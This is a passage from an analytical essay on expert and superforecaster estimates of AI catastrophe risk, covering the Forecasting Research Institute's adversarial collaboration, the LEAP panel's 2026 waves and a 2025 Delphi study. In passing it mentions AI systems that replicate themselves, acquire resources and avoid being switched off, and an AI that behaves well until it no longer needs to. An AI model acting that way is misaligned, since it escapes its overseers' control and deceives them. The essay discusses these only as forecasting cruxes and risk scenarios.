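The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists, including one from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The callers had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

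The sceptics received the extra reading and expert sessions, so the study is a better test of whether low estimates persist because of ignorance than of whether high estimates do.

### Who changed their estimates

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The report's abstract gives the final medians. People who quote 25% and 0.1%, the figures in Lohn's example about evidence and ignorance, are quoting the initial medians.

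Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The study didn't count those futures as existential catastrophes, so the lower estimate hardly reflects more optimism.

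Among the sceptics, five estimates rose, four fell, one stayed the same and one changed because of a typing error. Their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so the group showed no clear trend. One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher, which is the kind of conformity that Delphi organisers worry about.

Estimates also varied widely within the groups. The most worried sceptic's final estimate was 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' estimates differed by up to a factor of 20,000, far more than the 167-fold gap between the two groups' medians.

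### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The analysts could then work out the estimate for a no, because a coherent person's current estimate is the weighted average of the two:

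current estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks a warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030 and would raise her estimate to 35% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't appear must then be 15%, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. Her estimate has a 25% chance of rising 15 points and a 75% chance of falling 5 points, so the average size of the change is 7.5 points.

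Rosenberg and colleagues measured the change on a logarithmic scale instead, because they think going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. Their score, the value of information, is:

value = P(yes) × D(estimate if yes, current) + P(no) × D(estimate if no, current)

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 0.25 × 0.0264 + 0.75 × 0.0036, or about 0.0093. The highest possible score for someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance is 0.217, which she would get from a question whose answer would settle whether it will happen. Her warning sign scores 4.3% of that maximum. Most of the study's results are smaller, but a question that scores only a few percent can still be one that a person would watch closely.

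A forecaster's current estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates they might hold later, so they also cannot coherently expect to end up more worried than they are now. During a call, one sceptic guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the current estimate was therefore too low and raised it tenfold.

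There is also a limit to how far a sceptic can expect any question to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### The best questions for each side

The table shows each group's two highest-scoring questions among those due by 2030. Each figure is a separate group median, so the rows don't exactly fit the formula.

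| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes | Estimate if yes | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
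| Concerned | Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |

Each side's best question was whether people who shared its views would change their minds. This may be less tribal than it looks, because a superforecaster who reads in 2030 that other superforecasters have become alarmed can reasonably infer that something alarming has happened.

But this trust didn't extend outside the group. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers halved theirs. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The seven dismissed the researchers' estimates by giving them no weight, even if they fell. The concerned participants gave slightly more weight to the other side, with a median score of 0.43% for the question about superforecasters.

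Some popular topics of public debate scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether the US economy will grow by 4% a year, whether the US government will require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI-written apps will reach the top ten in Apple's App Store.

### How much of the gap one answer could close

The most useful question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, no other question due to be resolved by 2030 was expected to remove more disagreement.

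Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a pair they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive them further apart and a no would bring them closer. To average the two outcomes, the analysts pooled the pair's chances of a yes with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%:

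0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The 22.7-point gap is therefore expected to shrink by about one point. The report gives 1.2 points, apparently because it applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale (5.35%) to the gap in points.

Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. If Yael's own forecast of 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, since she can't expect her own estimate to fall and Blake's hardly moves. The gap shrinks only because the pooled figure gives some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely. The expected narrowing is therefore mostly a prediction that Yael will get better news than she expects and lower her estimate.

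Other questions would probably widen the gap. The question of whether alignment researchers will halve their estimates would increase a typical pair's disagreement from 30 points to about 33, because the concerned participant would become more worried if the researchers did not, and the sceptic wouldn't react either way.

Different expectations on any single question about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how forecasters would react to several surprises together, and a run of bad news might move a sceptic much further than one piece of it would.

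People may also not know how they would react. One question described two AI incidents, the second more destructive than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to consider the question and 17% when they had an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate without any incidents, and individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The group had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet policy attention was the main reason they gave for lowering them that spring.

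### Whether the sceptics had understood the arguments

After the tournament, Alexander and others suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. That is harder to believe of the collaboration's participants, who spent 80 hours on the subject. In a survey at the end, both sides listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics knew that the other side feared rapid progress, unsolved technical problems and reckless companies, and the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction required too many steps, with too little evidence for them.

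The researchers judged the match themselves, so the test was not blind. In a stricter test, readers would try to tell genuine statements from the other side's imitations. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. The report calls the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" seems about right.

The study provides less evidence on whether a lack of expertise explains the sceptics' views. Some sceptics admitted to being far outside their field on technical questions such as the price of computing power. Only two of the 11 were domain experts of any kind, while everyone in the concerned group was, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of being the sort of person who chooses to work on its dangers. An obvious improvement would be to add AI researchers who gave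 very low probabilities in the mass surveys.

Other adversarial collaborations have also ended without either side changing its beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters had mostly exchanged arguments. People who have already found an argument unconvincing may have little reason to change their minds when a better advocate repeats it.

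### Longer periods and broader harms

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of futures. In the table of median answers below, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
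| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI leads to the loss of over half the population, but not extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being from AI that nobody intended | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is very high | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is middling | 10% | 25.5% |
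| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |

The concerned participants gave higher probabilities than the sceptics to the best future as well as to the worst ones, so general pessimism doesn't explain their estimates. They expected AI to change life enormously, for better or worse, while the sceptics expected something more ordinary.

The first six rows are the bad outcomes. The median probability that at least one of them would happen by 2100 was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the sceptics, a much smaller gap than for existential catastrophe. For the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The concerned participants put nearly all of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics put 12% on the following century and 20% on the eight centuries after that.

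The headline finding of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that even some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". That is true only if "catastrophe" includes miserable lives as well as mass death. Before 2100, the sceptics' probability of a bad outcome comes mostly from very low well-being and hardly at all from extinction. The two groups' agreement over a thousand years may not mean much either, because most evidence of forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and both groups could easily have reached a figure near a third by guessing.

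The two groups still disagreed about this century when catastrophe was defined differently. The concerned forecasters gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period, and the sceptics gave 1%. The sceptics' low estimates therefore didn't depend only on expecting a few people to survive in remote places.

The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would develop more slowly than software, and society might choose not to use everything it could build.

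Commenting on the Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the question about replacing humans hard to interpret, because it might cover a world in which people happily follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests. He also objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. Someone with his views could look fairly sceptical in this study while being very worried about AI.

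### How far to trust a chain of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments were not really about AI. Sceptics tended to say that many separate things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while concerned participants said that many must go right for it to survive.

The two arguments can give extinction probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 250, even when none of the inputs looks extreme. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of extinction.

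Both results depend heavily on the assumption that the items in each list are independent. An AI far more capable than people might get through all five steps because of that capability, which would make 0.2% much too low. If one safeguard failed, a frightened government might strengthen the other four, and 67% would then be much too high. The two sides would have done better to argue about how the steps or safeguards depend on each other than about which list to use.

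The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments are a good guide to the future and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned participants thought the past was a poor guide to something so new, although they also used historical comparisons, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One of them lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% on learning that the record of humans driving related species to extinction was less bleak than expected.

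This difference in outlook plausibly explains why the sceptics didn't move, but it is the explanation that has been tested least directly. It is based on the researchers' interpretation of comments and calls, and "worldview" can easily become a label for whatever the other explanations don't cover. The researchers suggest checking whether the same people distrust theoretical arguments on other subjects, and whether people with such distrust forecast more accurately. The second check would be more valuable because it could show which habit of mind to prefer.

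The sceptics' refusal to change their estimates isn't evidence that they were unreasonable, because they named developments that would change their minds. If METR reported the dangerous abilities described in the forecasting question about it, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Several also didn't see their low estimates as a reason to relax. One thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

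### Asking experts for better questions

The Institute also interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would change their minds (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each first estimated the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that would shift this estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. Linking the events in this way produces a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

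The team turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters scored much as in the adversarial collaboration. The team then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the public sites.

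The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and the authorities responding badly. The second highest, 3.6%, went to a question about AI systems taking away people's ordinary rights by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. The best question from the public sites scored 0.28%.

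The ninefold improvement was measured against weak competition, since people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had written those questions to shed light on extinction. The scores also come from only eight people, all superforecasters and fairly sceptical, so they mainly show what might persuade sceptics. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while a small sample of experts also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI with human aims. As in the adversarial collaboration, McCaslin and colleagues had no sceptical experts or worried superforecasters, so they could not separate the effects of profession and opinion.

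### Questions that could get an early answer

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions have deadlines around 2030, but some could be answered yes sooner. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any open problem on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides whether AI supplied the key parts of a solution.

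The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group expected a yes to change its estimate of existential catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% after a yes and 24% after a no.

The METR question could also resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030. Most pairs would move closer together after a no, so any narrowing of the gap from this question is still some years away.

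## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's next big project after the adversarial collaboration was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. LEAP puts a few new questions each month to several hundred experts, whereas the adversarial collaboration gave 22 people eight weeks to argue about one main question. "Longitudinal" means that the same people take part in each wave, which should eventually show who changes their mind.

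### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard in the Institute's earlier studies.

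Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the team's lists, 280 (7%) took part. The other 59 experts presumably joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already on the lists. Self-selection is a much bigger concern for the experts than for the superforecasters, because 60 of the 67 superforecasters the team invited took part.

Among the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18%. Both differences could matter for catastrophe questions. Murphy and colleagues correct for them by raking, a standard polling technique that gives extra weight to underrepresented groups until the sample resembles the people invited. In the first wave, raking cut the share with effective altruism ties to 12% and raised the share at leading AI companies to 16%.

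Weighting the responses by raking made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves. But those waves asked about AI's progress, uses and social effects, and effective altruists' answers are more likely to differ from other members' on catastrophe. If effective altruists all answered above the panel's median, that median would be higher than the answers of 69% of the other members without weighting, and 57% with it. Weighting can't correct the results if the people who respond are more worried than similar people who don't.

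Each wave has five or six questions, and members write down their reasons. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best reasons. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes, or about eight minutes a question, including time to write the reasons. That is a short time to spend on a question about the death of a tenth of humanity. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median on one question was less than half as high when they had an hour to think instead of ten minutes.

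Murphy and colleagues summarise most answers by the median. They use the mean when members divide 100% between scenarios, because means still add up to 100% and medians may not. When a question is about a quantity, each member also gives a low value that they think the answer has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The team uses these to calculate how much of the total variation comes from members' own uncertainty and how much from their disagreement with each other. Across the first three waves, each accounted for almost exactly half. On yes-or-no questions about catastrophe, each member gives only one probability, so this method doesn't apply, and the median could be 5% whether the lower half of the panel answered 4% or 0.01%.

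### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause one.

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
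| AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The top row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which compares it with forecasts by AI models. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The panel's first wave also had a moderate scenario.

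The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. In the rapid row, the median rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year until 2050 and by half that afterwards. This implies that the yearly risk is higher before 2050, although subtracting one median from another gives only a rough guide.

Asking by scenario helps to separate two disagreements that a single number mixes together. Leave the moderate scenario aside, and take two forecasters who both accept the panel's 2% and 10% for 2100. One thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance and the other thinks it has a 10% chance:

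0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The first two forecasters' estimates differ threefold only because they expect AI to progress at different rates. A third forecaster also gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but thinks the risk is 0.5% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 0.14%, a twentieth of the second forecaster's, entirely because the two disagree about how dangerous AI would be.

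Anyone who accepts the panel's conditional figures must put the risk between 2% and 10%, whatever pace of AI progress they expect. So a sceptic at 0.1% and a pessimist at 25% must disagree with the panel about how dangerous AI is, not only about timelines. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. When Karger and Kuusela (2026) asked experts about AI's effects on the economy, the experts similarly disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do, and less about how soon it would come.

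The separation is incomplete, because the scenarios describe only the state of AI in 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then may still expect it to speed up in 2035, and their 2% estimate for 2100 would include that possibility. The fivefold ratio also doesn't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, because a forecaster who assumes rapid progress would count other dangers that may come with it, such as companies racing each other and governments choosing not to interfere.

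If slow and rapid progress were the only possible scenarios, the experts' medians for 2030 and 2050 would imply that they see about a 25% chance of rapid progress, and those for 2100 would imply 38%. The estimate should be the same for all three years, but medians from separate questions can be inconsistent even when each member's own answers are consistent, and people tend to favor 5% as an answer.

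The panel's first wave asked experts what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway, should answer 25% for rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected, and the Institute corrected the wording. The 23% therefore can't go into the formula above, though it happens to be close to the 25% that the medians imply.

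### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts for AI killing a tenth of humanity. On this question, their forecast is eight points higher than the experts'. The gap is modest, and with only 60 superforecasters some of it may be luck, but it counts against the idea that superforecasters are complacent about AI in general. The most likely explanation is that this question suits their usual methods, because they can consult a record of comparable events, and no such record exists for the death of 800 million people. Fifty deaths is about the toll of one bad transport accident,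 AI is spreading into systems that already fail from time to time, and the deadline is 24 years off.

The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for that larger catastrophe, so the ninth wave doesn't show whether the superforecasters' estimates are still lower, though they could easily be. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 50 people. The experts' medians for 2050 are 62% for an event that kills at least 50 people and 2% for the larger catastrophe, which imply that if the first happens, the chance of the second is about one in thirty. A superforecaster who put the first at 70% but thought that chance was one in three hundred would put the larger catastrophe at about 0.2%.

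Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The financial threshold looks harder to reach than the other. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects total cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach only $70 billion in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

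This forecast also has a fair chance of being resolved early. Experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying those by the experts' 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules before deaths reached that level.

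This argument can account for a large difference between two estimates. A forecaster who would otherwise put the probability of the catastrophe at 20%, but expects warnings to prevent it nine times out of ten, would estimate 2%. The argument also explains how the same person can reasonably give a high probability to the smaller event and a low one to the larger.

A smaller disaster can help prevent a larger one only if it comes early enough, governments respond to it, and their response addresses the danger that comes next. The first condition is doubtful for some of the routes to catastrophe that worry people most. An engineered pathogen might give no warning before the outbreak, and an AI system capable of planning might behave well until it no longer needed to. The optimists have a better case with a flawed AI controller in a power grid, which would probably cause a small failure before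 a widespread one.

On the second condition, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' median chance for 2034 was 75%. So the experts think governments may well act before any disaster on the scale of 50 deaths. Forecasters disagreed about what to infer from Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. Those who expected early restrictions saw it as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones argued that governments don't need to step in if companies hold back voluntarily.

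On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models had already been released, so the Institute didn't count this as restricting a release. The order shows that a government can step in without waiting for mass deaths. But restricting who may use a model does little to reduce the danger that a company will lose control of it on the company's own computers, so the third condition is still open.

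Forecasters also disagreed about how much of the total risk to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. Both scenarios leave a risk of about 5% from other causes, so the typical expert seems to think that rapid AI progress adds a new danger without changing the other risks much. Members who expect AI to play a part in every possible war or pandemic would object that almost no risk is separate from AI.

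A threshold based on deaths also leaves out harms that worried the panel. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

### Whether those who expected slow progress have moved

The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about where AI will stand in 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members had to divide 100% probability among the levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two waves' answers.

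| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' estimates started lower than the experts' and changed nearly twice as much, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's estimates started lowest and hardly changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

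The forecasters had reason to revise their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Another example came during the eighth wave. When the wave opened, the best AI system could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the wave still open, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

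Superforecasters now expect advanced AI slightly sooner than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. In 2022, under a different definition, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. If superforecasters still think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than the experts do, later timelines can no longer explain the difference.

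The eighth wave repeated the question about impact but not one about mass death, so it is unknown whether anyone's estimate of catastrophe changed along with their view of progress. The ninth wave's figures suggest that any change would be hard to see. A forecaster who accepts those figures, raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 35%, and lowers the chance of slow progress by the same amount should raise their estimate for 2100 from 4% to 4.8%, and many people would round both to 5%.

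### Comparing 2026 with 2022

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe of this size were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The 2026 figures are 0.3%, 2% and 5%, which makes it look as if experts became less worried about the later dates over four years in which AI advanced faster than most of them had expected.

The 2022 and 2026 figures are hard to compare because they come from different groups of people. The 2022 figures come from about 30 AI specialists in a tournament that attracted many effective altruists. The 2026 panel is more than ten times larger, economists and policy researchers make up a good part of it, and the Institute gives less weight to members with ties to effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the professions in the first three waves, but those waves covered progress and its effects, and forecasters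 who agree about progress can still disagree widely about danger.

The two groups also forecast under different conditions. The tournament's experts debated for four months, during which their median estimate of extinction risk fell by half, while the panel's members answer alone in under an hour.

The 2030 figures also cover different lengths of time. The tournament ended just over eight years before the end of 2030, and the ninth wave closed four and a half years before it. Spread evenly over the remaining years, the ninth wave's 0.3% is about 50% more risk per year than the tournament's 0.35% in 2022. So one could read the two surveys as showing that experts have become more worried about this decade but less worried about the century.

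A better comparison would ask the same people the ninth wave's questions again. The Institute plans to start repeating earlier questions in the panel's second year. The result will depend on which experts still respond. The number completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

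## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Between September and November 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts could read each other's answers and revise their own, whereas LEAP's members fill in each survey alone. The Delphi results came out in June 2026, within days of the close of LEAP's ninth wave. According to MIT, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies meant very different things by "catastrophe".

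### Who took part

To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team emailed people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted an open self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panelists (40% of the panel) came through the networks or the form, for which the team could not track response rates.

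Of the members who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people worked at a leading AI company.

The experts chose which of the 24 risks they knew about and estimated the severity of only those. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems, so no probability in the study comes from all 272.

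### A hundred points over five levels

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Putting 10 points on the top level meant giving catastrophe a 10% chance. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three of them.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
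| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

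Harm of one kind was enough, so an expert could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. It raised the threshold to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panel member asked where to put them.

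Each expert divided the points twice, once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were, with no new measures against AI risk. The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The team kept the second description short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, and accepts that they may have imagined quite different policies. One expert objected to "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers don't economise on safety.

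### What they estimated

The five risks with the highest average severity are below. The percentages are mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by late 2030.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
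| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons design, hacking and similar abilities, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI pursuing the wrong goals, or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

The experts gave every risk a lower average severity with mitigations, as would be expected, since they had just rated the same risks without them. They expected ordinary cost-effective efforts to remove less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, which remained above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

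Even with mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others. One expert illustrated that risk with a kidney test that overestimates how healthy some patients are, so they miss out on transplants. The expert estimated that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, far fewer than a million.

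The answer format may be partly responsible. A person with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. If a quarter of a group did this and everyone else put no points on catastrophe, the mean would be 5%. The format could also lower estimates, as it may have when AI Impacts had researchers divide 100% among five outcomes.

### Twenty-four figures that can't be added

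Eighteen risks of at least 10% each add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

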